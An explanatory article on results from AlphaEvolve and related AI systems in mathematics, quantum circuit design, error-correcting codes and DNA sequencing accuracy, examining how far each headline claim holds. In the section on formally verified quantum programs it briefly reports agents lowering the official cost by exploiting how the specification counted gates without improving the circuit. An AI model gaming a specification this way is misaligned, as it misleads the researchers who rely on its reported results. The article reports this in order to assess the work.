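The same paper covers MAX-3-CUT and MAX-4-CUT, where the task is to divide the points of a graph into three or four groups so that as many lines as possible run between different groups. Here the algorithm guarantees a share of the best possible number, so a lower factor makes a stronger hardness result. For MAX-4-CUT, the new gadget lowered the factor from 85/86, or about 0.988, to 0.987. For MAX-3-CUT, the new gadget gave 55/57, about 0.965. This was the best result from a gadget applied to Håstad's equations, but a different kind of proof had already reached a stronger factor of 16/17, about 0.941, in 2014.

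Scoring these gadgets was hard because the evaluator had to consider every way of dividing the points. There are nearly five million ways to put the 14 points of a MAX-3-CUT gadget into three groups, and about 275 billion ways to put the 19 points of the MAX-4-CUT gadget into four. Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to speed up the evaluator by a factor of about 10,000. Some of the faster evaluators it produced gave wrong answers. A set of test cases and a second language model acting as judge together caught enough of them, but neither was sufficient alone. The theorems don't depend on the faster evaluators, because the researchers checked the final gadgets with a slow program that goes through every case.

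Later work has overtaken the MAX-3-CUT result. In August, Heilman (2026) proved in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* that guaranteeing more than about 0.836 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. This conjecture concerns the difficulty of satisfying many simple equations at once. OpenAI then proved it in *The unique games theorem*, a preprint of 23 September 2026 that *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) cites. An algorithm from the 1990s already guarantees 0.836, so the two proofs make this the exact limit for MAX-3-CUT, provided that P and NP differ. The old record of 85/86 for MAX-4-CUT came from the 2014 result for MAX-3-CUT, so a similar argument may now improve on AlphaEvolve's 0.987. For the metric travelling salesman problem, 111/110 appears to remain the best factor.

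The paper's other results are about random graphs in which every point has the same small number of lines. In one case, each point has four lines, and the aim is to certify an upper limit on the share of lines that any division of the points into two groups can cut. AlphaEvolve found a graph suggesting that no fast algorithm can certify a limit below 0.911, up from 0.875. The researchers proved by ordinary analysis that certifying 0.916 is possible, which nearly settles the question. The 0.911 result is weaker than those on travelling salesmen and cuts because it depends on a conjecture about such graphs.

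Nagda and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve failed to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which was then the smallest size for which nobody had an example. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places, and a computer can check a candidate very quickly. AlphaEvolve also failed to reproduce a matrix with 428 rows, even though the construction had been public since 2005. A fast evaluator is evidently not enough if the scores of imperfect attempts don't guide the search towards a perfect one.

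### From constructions to proofs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, is the broadest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. It covers 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some open and others with known answers. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but fell short of the published result in others. The researchers included problems they had tried only briefly, which makes the list more informative than a selection of successes.

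On average, preparing a problem took a few hours at most. For a problem about how evenly a function can spread out when combined with itself, a cheap language model was enough to beat the published bound for a few dollars. A harder problem needed a more capable model. The researchers think specialists could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. They see AlphaEvolve's advantage as working through many problems without an expert having to supervise each one.

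Expert advice still made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets in a plane with a finite number of points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain some line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's best sets were clearly larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately began finding better sets and eventually matched the known size, apart from smaller terms. Nobody can give that hint with certainty for an open problem.

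A construction for one size proves a result only for that size. To get a general theorem, the researchers looked for programs that worked for many sizes and then tried to prove that they work for every size. Their best example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The goal is to make such a set as small as possible in a space with p points along each axis, where p is a prime number and the arithmetic wraps around at p.

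In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule that works whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. The set it produces has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the space. Earlier work had the same first two terms but was less precise about the rest. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then derived the formula and proved it. Another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

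In four and five dimensions, AlphaEvolve also found sets and Deep Think wrote proofs, but the researchers had to check the proofs by hand. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers noticed that the four-dimensional set was very close to one in the literature that they had not given to AlphaEvolve. The improvements in all three cases affect only the smaller terms of the formulas.

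People contributed more to the result on Nikodym sets in three or more dimensions. AlphaEvolve's first construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. The resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one in the literature, and Tao developed it into a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's construction was a good starting point but doesn't appear in the final theorem. Its examples for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture led to a second paper by Tao.

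The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that combine standard ideas in ways nobody has had time to try. They don't recommend it for problems that need a new idea. It also works better when the score changes gradually. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, for example, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched.

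### Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a public website tracks. In its May 2026 post, Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve "helped solve Erdős problems" alongside mathematicians such as Tao, but doesn't identify the problems.

The clearest documented case is Problem 1026. The problem is to find how large a share of a sequence's total one can always collect by picking numbers that steadily rise or steadily fall. Nagda and colleagues summarize Tao's account of how it was solved in less than 48 hours. AlphaEvolve generated the sequences that make this share as small as possible. Contributors to an online discussion supplied mathematical ideas, and AI tools searched the literature for related results. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from another company, then produced a formal proof in Lean.

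AlphaEvolve therefore did not solve Problem 1026 alone. A single sequence can show that the guaranteed share is no larger than some value, but a proof is needed to show that every sequence reaches that value. AlphaEvolve's good examples helped the others see what they had to prove. Tao similarly says in Google DeepMind's post that quick tests for counterexamples improve mathematicians' intuition and make rigorous proofs easier to find.

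Several of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also go back to Erdős, including one about packing squares into a larger square and one about points in convex polygons. Trying the system on an Erdős problem or improving a bound does not necessarily mean solving it.

### Matrix multiplication with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's May 2025 method multiplies two 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The standard method uses 64, and Strassen's uses 49. Strassen's method multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, so applying it twice to multiply 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by expanding its formulas and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

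Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be repeated. A 16×16 matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid whose entries are themselves 4×4 matrices. Two rounds of the new method take 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications, while Strassen's approach takes 2,401. The saving grows with each further round. In practice, extra additions and data movement can easily cancel this saving.

Readers soon objected that Abraham Waksman had published a method in 1970 that multiplies 4×4 matrices with only 46 multiplications. But Waksman's method requires xy to equal yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. It therefore fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can, because it keeps the factors in order. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had found a repeatable method with 47 multiplications in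 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

The claim therefore holds for repeatable methods over the complex numbers, but not for 4×4 multiplication in general. Within weeks, in June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that still uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

### Direct proofs by AI models

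Nagda and colleagues also tried asking language models for gadgets directly, instead of evolving search programs, but without success. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Ultra couldn't even reproduce a gadget for a related problem that had been published years earlier. In their paper on Ramsey numbers, Nagda and colleagues still considered it unclear whether direct prompting could find record-breaking graphs.

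By October 2026, Cremer had raised the lower bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and the one for R(8,10) from 343 to 345 (*Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote and ran the search programs while Cremer suggested strategies. It first improved the R(8,10) bound to 344, in less than two hours. In three separate ChatGPT sessions, GPT-6 Pro found other graphs that prove the bound of 344, each time from a one-sentence request to improve the bound.

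Cremer's searches added points to published graphs, whereas AlphaEvolve started with an empty graph. The two projects also improved bounds on different Ramsey numbers, so the results don't show which approach is stronger. But Cremer's results show that setting such a record no longer requires a system like AlphaEvolve or a carefully designed scoring rule. Both projects' results are equally easy to check. Three independent programs confirmed each of Cremer's graphs, and none took more than eight seconds.

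In *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026) also used a language model, GPT-5.6, when choosing gadgets for travelling salesman problems in which every distance is 1 or 2. They raised the hardness factor for this special case from 535/534 to 2639/2634. The new factor is much closer to 1 than AlphaEvolve's 111/110 for the general metric problem, so it doesn't replace that result.

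The larger difference is that direct proofs can establish statements that no single example can settle. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture describes how this number grows as the set of points gets larger, so the model had to give arbitrarily large arrangements and prove that together they contradict it. AlphaEvolve can suggest a pattern of this kind, as it did for Kakeya sets, but a person or another system has to supply the proof.

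In *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers*, Bradač (2026) proved how fast the Ramsey number R(s,k) grows as k increases with s fixed. For s = 5, it grows like k⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Bradač had first posted a weaker bound in May, and an internal OpenAI model was then used to close the remaining gap. The theorem covers infinitely many Ramsey numbers, but it doesn't give the value of R(4,20) or improve any bound in AlphaEvolve's table.

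Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, The Decoder reported in May 2026. Formal proofs remove much of this work because a computer can check them step by step. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a formal version in Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's October 2026 post "The Mathocalypse".

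## Quantum circuits run on Google's Willow processor

The quantum result in the May 2026 post comes from an experiment that Google's quantum computing group published in October 2025 with chemists at the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers elsewhere. *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes* describes how they measured the magnetic behaviour of two small molecules in the laboratory and used Willow to help work out the molecules' shapes. AlphaEvolve supplied the circuits (sequences of operations on qubits) for the larger molecule. Unlike a Ramsey graph, which is either valid or not, a circuit of this kind is only approximately right, so it has to be judged by its measured errors.

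### Reading a molecule's shape from an echo

Chemists often determine a molecule's structure by nuclear magnetic resonance. Some atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen, have a property called spin that makes them behave like tiny magnets. A spectrometer tips the spins with radio pulses in a strong magnetic field and records the signal they emit. Nearby spins interact, and the interaction weakens with the cube of the distance between them, so the signal contains information about how far apart the atoms are. Current methods can measure distances of up to about 6 ångströms (six ten-billionths of a metre) between two carbon atoms.

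To reach further, the researchers used an echo. They magnetized one carbon nucleus and let the disturbance spread through the molecule's hydrogen nuclei. A sequence of radio pulses then reversed the process, returning the magnetization to the carbon. In the main version, they rotated some distant hydrogen spins just before the reversal. If the disturbance had already reached those spins, the rotation weakened the echo. How quickly the echo weakens therefore depends on distances throughout the molecule. Physicists call the strength of such an echo an out-of-time-ordered correlator.

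Researchers infer the shape from the echo by calculating what echo each possible shape would produce and seeing which fits the measurements best. The number of states in this calculation doubles with every extra spin, so ordinary computers soon can't compute an exact answer. A quantum processor can instead simulate the process, using one qubit for each spin.

The researchers tried this on toluene, a ring of carbon atoms with a methyl group attached, and on 3',5'-dimethylbiphenyl, which has two rings joined by a bond. For toluene, they estimated the already known distance between two neighbouring hydrogen atoms on the ring. The rings of dimethylbiphenyl can twist against each other, and the researchers wanted to find the preferred angle between them. They drew up nine candidate models, each with a different preferred angle, and used Willow to calculate the echo for each.

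### Two kinds of error

In a real molecule, all the spins act on one another at the same time. A quantum processor has to apply the interactions pair by pair, and the order affects the result, just as turning a book about two different axes leaves it in a different position depending on which turn comes first. The standard remedy is Trotterization, which divides the time into short steps and applies every interaction briefly in each step. For two interactions A and B, a total time t and k steps, the simplest version is:

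e^(−i(A+B)t) ≈ (e^(−iAt/k) × e^(−iBt/k))^k

The left side is the true evolution, with both interactions acting at once. The right side, called a first-order Trotter formula, alternates between them k times and approaches the left side as k grows.

More steps also require more gates, the basic operations on qubits, and every gate adds a small error. Dimethylbiphenyl has 15 relevant spins, so there are 105 pairs. The experiment used a line of qubits in which only neighbours can interact, so the circuit also has to swap the spins along the line until each has been next to every other.

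For toluene, the researchers estimated that short steps would take 3,600 two-qubit gates. If each gate works 99.8% of the time, the circuit runs without a fault only about 0.07% of the time. With 540 gates, the number in their deepest toluene circuits, the figure is about 34%. They therefore used longer steps and accepted a worse approximation.

The final result includes an approximation error, which is the difference between the exact echo and the one a perfect processor would compute from the circuit. Willow's faults add a hardware error. The table gives both errors on a scale where the echo starts at 1.

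| | Toluene | 3',5'-dimethylbiphenyl |
|---|---|---|
| Spins, and qubits used | 9 | 15 |
| Circuits designed by | Researchers | AlphaEvolve |
| Approximation error | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Hardware error | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| Estimate using Willow | 2.44 ± 0.04 Å | 40° ± 3° |
| Estimate using an ordinary computer | 2.47 ± 0.01 Å | 41.5° ± 0.2° |
| Independent evidence | 2.46 ± 0.01 Å (published value) | Agrees within the error (separate resonance experiment) |

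### A program that writes circuits

AlphaEvolve evolved Python functions that generate a circuit for any given time and molecular shape, rather than designing individual circuits. The researchers wrote the seed program, a first-order Trotter formula for 15 qubits.

The evaluator generated a circuit for every combination of time and shape in its data, simulated each circuit on ordinary computers and compared the echo with the exact value. The score was the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight than small ones. The evaluator rejected any program whose circuits had too many gates. To save time, it averaged each echo over 250 random starting states instead of all 32,768, and it kept the same random choices throughout a search so that lucky draws wouldn't affect the ranking.

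Each prompt included a table of the current program's errors, so the language model could target the times and shapes where the errors were largest. The researchers ran several searches in parallel and regularly restarted them from the best program so far.

The researchers also added instructions to the prompts at random, some written by hand and some by a language model. The instructions fell into five groups: tuning to the molecule's parameters, the molecule's layout, knowledge of quantum computing, the number of gates, and general advice. In the run the researchers analysed, the instructions on parameter tuning brought by far the largest improvement, followed by those on the molecule's layout. The tuning instructions suggested, for example, changing the length of the time steps or the strength of the interactions according to the molecule's shape.

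This ranking comes from a single line of programs, and some of the tuning made sense only after earlier changes based on quantum computing. Other runs took completely different routes but reliably reached a similar error.

The final program has about 1,300 lines. It first calculates how many gates one time step needs, then chooses a number of steps that fits the limit. It also removes gates that can't affect the final measurement. Each of its main ideas comes from at least one instruction in the prompts, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to combine and tune them.

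A circuit can produce the right echo without resembling what happens in the molecule. The researchers tried to rule this out by scoring each program across many different times and shapes and by reading the final code, but they say the question needs more work. The program sometimes gave good circuits for values between those in its data but commonly failed outside that range, which suggests that part of its accuracy comes from tuning to these cases.

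### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve's circuits had "10x lower error than previous conventionally optimized baselines". The matching figures are in the October 2025 paper, where the mean approximation error falls from 10.4% for the seed program to 0.82% for the evolved one, a nearly thirteenfold reduction. The seed program was a weaker baseline than "conventionally optimized" suggests, because it took the gate limit and the molecule's shape as inputs but used neither.

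The tenfold figure doesn't include hardware error. On Willow, dimethylbiphenyl's circuits used up to 792 two-qubit gates, and the results differed from an exact simulation of the same circuits by a root-mean-square error of 0.05. The researchers got the error down to 0.05 only with heavy correction. They measured how the signal changed as they increased the noise, then extrapolated to zero noise. In the worst case, faults had shrunk the signal to 0.15 of its proper size before correction.

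If the two errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a hardware error of 0.05, the total would be about 0.115 for the seed program's circuits and 0.051 for AlphaEvolve's. By this rough estimate, AlphaEvolve more than halved the total error, and almost all of the rest came from the hardware.

Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve's optimizations "made it possible" to run complex molecular simulations on Willow. This can only refer to the dimethylbiphenyl simulation, because people designed the circuits for the toluene simulation.

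### Ordinary computers can still do the job

Both molecules are small enough for ordinary computers to simulate exactly, and those simulations gave more precise answers than Willow did. Using AlphaEvolve for dimethylbiphenyl also depended on exact simulation, because the evaluator needed the exact echo for every time and shape before the search could start. The same method therefore can't work for a molecule that is too large to simulate. The researchers suggest applying ideas from the evolved program to larger molecules, but they haven't yet shown that this works.

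The researchers estimate that simulating 50 spins with straightforward Trotter formulas would take between 100,000 and a million gates, at least a hundred times as many as they ran. They also tested two classical methods on a simplified chain of spins and found that both worked less well as the chain grew.

Those tests don't show that a quantum processor would outperform classical computers. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, review several experiments in which companies reported that one had. Other researchers then used better classical methods to challenge or qualify some of the claims. Kshetrimayum and colleagues point out that the best classical method for a given problem is often unclear, so the standard a quantum processor has to beat keeps changing.

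### Error-correcting codes for chemistry

Longer calculations will need error correction, which spreads information over several qubits so that the processor can repair a few faults. In *Evolving Quantum Error-Correcting Encodings for Molecular Simulation*, Heitritter, Brown and Hardikar (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for error-correcting codes. They work at qBraid, a quantum computing company that had early access to the cloud service.

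A quantum computer must represent a molecule's electrons in qubits before it can simulate them. The textbook method uses one qubit for each state an electron can occupy, and designers can then protect each qubit with a separate code. qBraid used a method that builds the protection into the representation. The designer draws a graph, which largely determines how many qubits the code needs and how many faults it can correct.

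A code's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit faults that can turn one valid state into another. A distance-3 code can correct any one fault, and a distance-5 code can correct any two. For molecules, earlier codes of the same type as qBraid's had a distance of at most 3.

AlphaEvolve evolved a Python function that takes a description of the molecule and returns a design. At first the score mainly rewarded distance. AlphaEvolve reached distance 7 for all three test molecules, but only by joining every point in the graph to every other, which took 98 qubits per molecule. Heitritter and colleagues then made distance 5 a fixed requirement and rewarded designs for using fewer resources. AlphaEvolve started from a program that needed 272 qubits for the three molecules together and reduced the total to 168 after trying 1,411 candidates.

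Most of the reduction in qubits comes from having fewer lines at each point. A point with v lines needs v/2 qubits, rounded up. Two of the molecules have 12 electron states, so joining each point to the other 11 takes 6 qubits per point, or 72 in total. The winning program removes a ring of 12 lines, which leaves 9 lines at each point and lowers the requirement to 5 qubits per point, or 60 in total. It removes lines that don't correspond to interactions in the molecule, because removing lines that do would make the simulation more complicated.

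The baseline protects each electron state with its own 25-qubit surface code, a standard type of error-correcting code. It needs 800 qubits for the three molecules, 4.2 to 5 times as many as AlphaEvolve's designs, depending on the molecule. A more compact 17-qubit code would need 2.8 to 3.4 times as many as AlphaEvolve's designs. General-purpose codes could protect 12 electron states with about 35 to 45 qubits, fewer than AlphaEvolve's 60, but calculating with the encoded electrons would be more complicated.

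In calculations with one fault per thousand qubits, AlphaEvolve's three codes lost stored information 3.4 to 3.8 times less often than the surface-code baseline. The calculations assume that the processor detects faults perfectly. In practice, detection would be harder than with a surface code, because each check involves 11 to 16 qubits instead of four. The comparison covers only storage, and qBraid has not run the codes on a quantum processor.

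Heitritter and colleagues repeated the search with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The new search started from the same seed, found the same rule and also reached 168 qubits. Its program was more general than AlphaEvolve's, which has separate instructions for graphs with 10 and 12 points. The ShinkaEvolve program later produced distance-5 codes for water and other molecules not used in the search.

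A random search also found 60-qubit codes for the two larger test molecules, and it needed 50 qubits for the smallest, compared with AlphaEvolve's 48. But the researchers had given the random search a list of graph types that included the successful one, while AlphaEvolve had to find that type itself.

### Circuits that come with proofs

qBraid's evaluator, like the one for the Willow circuits, could calculate exact answers because the systems were small. A circuit with thousands of qubits is generally too large to simulate, so test runs can't provide a score. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used mathematical proofs instead.

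In this work, also from Google, teams of AI agents based on Gemini 4 designed the circuits and wrote the proofs. The work did not use AlphaEvolve, though Shirobokov helped develop that system. Shirobokov and colleagues contrast the team approach with AlphaEvolve's single search loop. Each researcher could organize a team differently. The teams shared results on a wiki and held an online conference every four hours to criticize one another's ideas.

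People first wrote a specification in Lean of what the circuit had to do and how to count the resources it used. The agents filled in the circuit and proved that it was correct and used no more resources than they claimed. A separate program then checked the proofs and confirmed that the agents hadn't changed the specification.

One task concerned nuclear fusion. Hydrogen fuel ignites only if the fast alpha particles from the reaction give enough of their energy back to the fuel. The circuit simulates an alpha particle moving among 216 protons and 218 electrons. The resources it needs are measured by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, a type of gate that is resource-intensive on an error-corrected processor. The baseline was a 2024 design by Nicholas Rubin, a co-author of the new paper, and colleagues.

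The agents' circuit needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650 and about nine times fewer T gates, a combined reduction of 11.8 times. Most of the improvement comes from using the electrons' positions, rather than their momentum, to calculate the electrical forces. At most two electrons can occupy the same point, so the circuit no longer has to allow for arrangements with more. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

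The Lean proof for the fusion circuit guarantees an error of no more than 0.01 for every physically possible state of the electrons, whereas a numerical score covers only the cases the evaluator tested. The proof also establishes the computing resources the circuit requires.

Where tests are possible, they can still account for most of the improvement. For a circuit that computes the arcsine function, the agents at first used only gates that an ordinary computer can simulate quickly. Their best circuit needed about 260 times fewer resources than the baseline. They then used proofs to explore circuits that are harder to test, which reduced the resources needed by another 11%.

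A proof can't reveal a flaw in the specification itself. In some cases, agents lowered the official cost by exploiting how the specification counted certain gates, without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid for the specification as written, so the researchers and agents had to revise the specification. The flawed evaluator in AlphaEvolve's triangle problem had the same kind of weakness.

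No existing processor could run the fusion circuit. It needs 4,338 error-corrected qubits, each made up of many physical qubits, and Willow has 105 physical qubits in total. A single run takes about 100 billion T gates, and the full calculation needs 500 runs. The first error-corrected processors are projected to perform around a million operations.

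## Fewer errors in DNA sequencing

AlphaEvolve's improvement to DNA sequencing is part of a commercial product, unlike the quantum circuits. PacBio's Revio instrument corrects reading errors with DeepConsensus, an AI model that PacBio and Google developed together. In 2026, PacBio released a version of DeepConsensus that Google had trained in a new way, using code that AlphaEvolve had improved.

### From repeated passes to one sequence

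DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine works out the order of the bases in fragments of DNA. Geneticists call the sequence of one fragment a read.

PacBio's HiFi sequencing starts by attaching a loop of DNA to each end of a double-stranded fragment to form a closed circle. An enzyme copies the circle repeatedly, and the instrument records a flash of light for each base the enzyme adds. According to *Applications of long-read sequencing to Mendelian genetics*, the fragments are 10,000 to 30,000 bases long. The enzyme copies a shorter fragment more times, which makes the final read more accurate.

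A single pass contains many errors, but they are often in different places in different passes, so software can combine the passes into a more accurate consensus. Most of the errors are extra or missing bases, which shift everything after them, so the software has to line up the passes before comparing them at each position. Long runs of the same base are especially difficult because seven As in a row look much like eight.

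PacBio originally built the consensus with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence from noisy signals. DeepConsensus corrects that draft using a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. The original version processed each read in windows of 100 bases. For each window, it received the draft, up to 20 passes and details of the light signal, such as the length of each flash. It estimated the probability of each of the four bases and of a gap at each position. The software kept the most likely symbol, removed the gaps and joined the windows.

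After DeepConsensus runs, another program compares many reads with a reference genome and lists the variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference. Google released a model for this step, DeepVariant, in 2018, four years before DeepConsensus. The two are easy to confuse because the May 2026 post reports an improvement to DeepConsensus as a reduction in variant detection errors. A better variant finder can also reduce those errors, without any change to the reads. For example, Google Research's *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0* reports about 52% fewer errors on PacBio data than with the previous release of DeepVariant.

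### Training with alignments

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct answers. AlphaEvolve helped change the loss that Google uses to train DeepConsensus.

Comparing sequences position by position would make a poor loss. Suppose the true sequence is CAGTCAGT and the model predicts AGTCAGT. The prediction has only one error, the missing C at the start, but none of its seven bases matches the true base in the same position. DeepConsensus therefore uses an alignment loss, which first matches up the two sequences and allows for extra and missing bases. For any one way of matching them, the loss is:

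loss = sum of −log(probability of the correct base) over matched positions + sum of −log(probability of a gap) over unmatched predicted positions + γ × number of missed bases

A matched position adds about 0.01 if the model gave the correct base a probability of 99%, and about 0.69 if the probability was 50%. The second term penalizes the model for predicting a base where there should be none, and γ is a fixed penalty for each base it misses.

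Two sequences can be aligned in a huge number of ways. The final loss is a smooth minimum over all these alignments, so the best one counts most but others can also contribute. This makes the loss easier to use in training but also lets misleading alignments influence what the model learns. In the example, the first CAGT of the true sequence matches the second CAGT just as well as it matches itself.

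A band excludes such distant matches. Each alignment can be drawn as a path across a table with the predicted sequence along one side and the true sequence along the other. Each extra or missing base moves the path away from the diagonal, and banded alignment allows only paths that stay close to it. In a table of 100 by 100 cells, a band that reaches five cells to either side of the diagonal contains 1,070 of the 10,000 cells.

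Programmers usually use bands to save computing time. *RAPIDx* (2022), which describes a hardware accelerator for comparing sequences, uses one because the best path normally stays near the diagonal. Google's researchers wanted to know whether a band could also make DeepConsensus more accurate. A band that is too narrow can exclude the correct alignment, while a very wide one excludes almost nothing.

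### An abandoned idea

According to PacBio's post of 30 April 2026, Google's team had tried banded alignment before it had access to AlphaEvolve. Early experiments showed no measurable gain, so the team stopped working on the idea but left some of the code in place.

When the team later applied AlphaEvolve to DeepConsensus, the system picked out these unused functions and improved both the code and its settings, which made DeepConsensus more accurate. The team then used AlphaEvolve and Gemini to analyse and extend the method.

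They called the extension a "convex hull", a term from geometry for the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. It widens the band towards the diagonal edge of the prediction window. The model's output can include gaps, which may make it longer than the true sequence and move the correct path away from the main diagonal. PacBio's diagram shows two overlapping bands, one around the diagonal and a longer one that allows for predicted gaps.

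In the May post, Aaron Wenger of PacBio calls the result "the solution the Google team discovered using AlphaEvolve". PacBio's longer account suggests that AlphaEvolve revived an earlier idea. People had thought of using a band and written the first version, and AlphaEvolve found a version that worked. This was still a real contribution, because the failed experiments had tested only some ways of building the band. A team with many other ideas may reasonably give up after a few attempts, whereas AlphaEvolve can keep varying the details.

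It is unclear whether AlphaEvolve would have produced a band without the old functions. Banded alignment is a standard technique, so Gemini could well have generated it anyway. A search without the old code would help settle this, but PacBio doesn't describe one. It also doesn't report separate results for the tuned band and the convex hull, so it is unknown how much of the gain came before people rejoined the work.

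The evaluator for such a search needs a fixed test, such as the accuracy of the finished reads, because a new loss function could give a lower value just by ignoring some of the model's mistakes. Before running that test, the evaluator has to train a model with each new loss function. The original DeepConsensus was trained on 128 TPU cores, although a search could use smaller models or shorter training runs. PacBio doesn't say which test Google used or how many candidates AlphaEvolve tried.

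### What the Q30 figure measures

Geneticists express the accuracy of a read as a quality score, Q:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(error probability)

Each increase of 10 means a tenth as many errors.

| Quality | Chance of error per base | Expected errors in a read of 15,000 bases |
|---|---|---|
| Q20 | 1 in 100 | 150 |
| Q30 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
| Q40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |

With the new DeepConsensus, the share of reads that reach Q30 rose from 47.9% to 53.2%, so the same number of reads includes about 11% more of this quality. PacBio calls the figure "empirical", which normally means that it comes from comparing reads with a known sequence, not from the model's own estimate of its accuracy.

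PacBio also says the model's quality estimates have become more reliable near Q20, the minimum for a HiFi read. Errors in those estimates matter most near this threshold, where they can make the instrument reject a good read or keep a bad one.

The 53.2% is a share of whole reads, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure in Revio's specifications, which is 90% of individual bases reaching Q30 for fragments of 15,000 to 20,000 bases. A few unreliable bases can greatly lower a whole read's score. If 1% of a read's bases each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, they alone produce an average of one error per 1,000 bases of the read. The read then can't score above Q30, however accurate the other 99% are.

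According to PacBio's *Technical overview Revio system v13.5 + SPRQ-Nx chemistry and SMRT Link v26.1* (2026), the baseline was the model in the previous instrument software, version 13.3, which dates to December 2024 (*Revio system ICS Release Notes v13.3*, 2024). PacBio compared the two models on data from SPRQ-Nx, its new set of sequencing chemicals. The old model had trained only on data from the previous chemistry, SPRQ, while the new one had trained on data from both.

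Some of the gain could therefore come from the training data and not from the banded loss. PacBio found that the new model performed similarly on both chemistries, which suggests they don't differ much and this effect may be small. Training two models on the same data, one with the old loss and one with the new, would show how much the loss contributed. The technical overview is also inconsistent about what PacBio counted. Its text gives the increase as a share of reads, but the chart next to it shows a share of bases. The two can differ because longer reads contain more bases.

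### What the 30% figure measures

A variant detection error is either a real variant the program misses or a false one it reports. Google DeepMind's post gives the 30% reduction in these errors, but neither the post nor PacBio's account specifies the DNA sample, the list of known variants used to check the results, the amount of sequencing or the types of variant behind this figure.

The 30% can't be calculated from the Q30 figures. A variant finder compares many reads of the same place in the genome, so it can often discount a random error in one of them. An error that recurs in many reads, such as a wrong count in a long run of As, is harder to discount. A new model that mainly removes recurring errors could therefore greatly improve variant detection while changing the average read only slightly. The Q30 share also rises when a read improves from Q29 to Q30, but not when one improves from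 Q31 to Q39.

The amount of sequencing can change how much DeepConsensus helps. Google and PacBio tested the original version on two reference samples, sequenced on PacBio's chips, called SMRT Cells. DeepConsensus reduced variant detection errors by an average of 25% with data from two cells per sample, but by only 8% with three, because the extra reads had already corrected many of the same errors. The researchers had also trained a new version of DeepVariant for the corrected reads, so the improvement didn't come from the reads alone.

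Results also vary from run to run. PacBio's technical overview lists nine runs of a well-studied human sample, HG002, all with the new software. It reports variant detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of real variants found with the share of reported variants that are real, and has a maximum of 1. For small insertions and deletions, the scores ranged from 0.9843 to 0.9898. The distance from 1 is roughly proportional to the number of errors, so the best run had about 35% fewer errors than the worst, even though it produced less data. A fair test of a new model therefore requires running the old and new models on the same raw data. PacBio's nine runs don't include that comparison, so they can't be used to check the 30% figure.

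### Gains with other causes

PacBio's announcements include several other improvements alongside these two figures. *DeepConsensus improves the accuracy of sequences with a gap-aware sequence transformer*, the 2022 paper that introduced the model, reported 42% fewer errors in reads and 24% fewer in variant detection than with the hidden Markov model. Those gains predate AlphaEvolve.

| Figure | Compared with | Main cause |
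|---|---|---|
| 42% fewer errors in reads | Hidden Markov model | Original DeepConsensus |
| 24% fewer variant detection errors | Hidden Markov model | Original DeepConsensus |
| Reads at Q30 up from 47.9% to 53.2% | DeepConsensus in version 13.3 | Banded loss, perhaps helped by new training data |
| 30% fewer variant detection errors | Baseline not specified | Changes made with AlphaEvolve |
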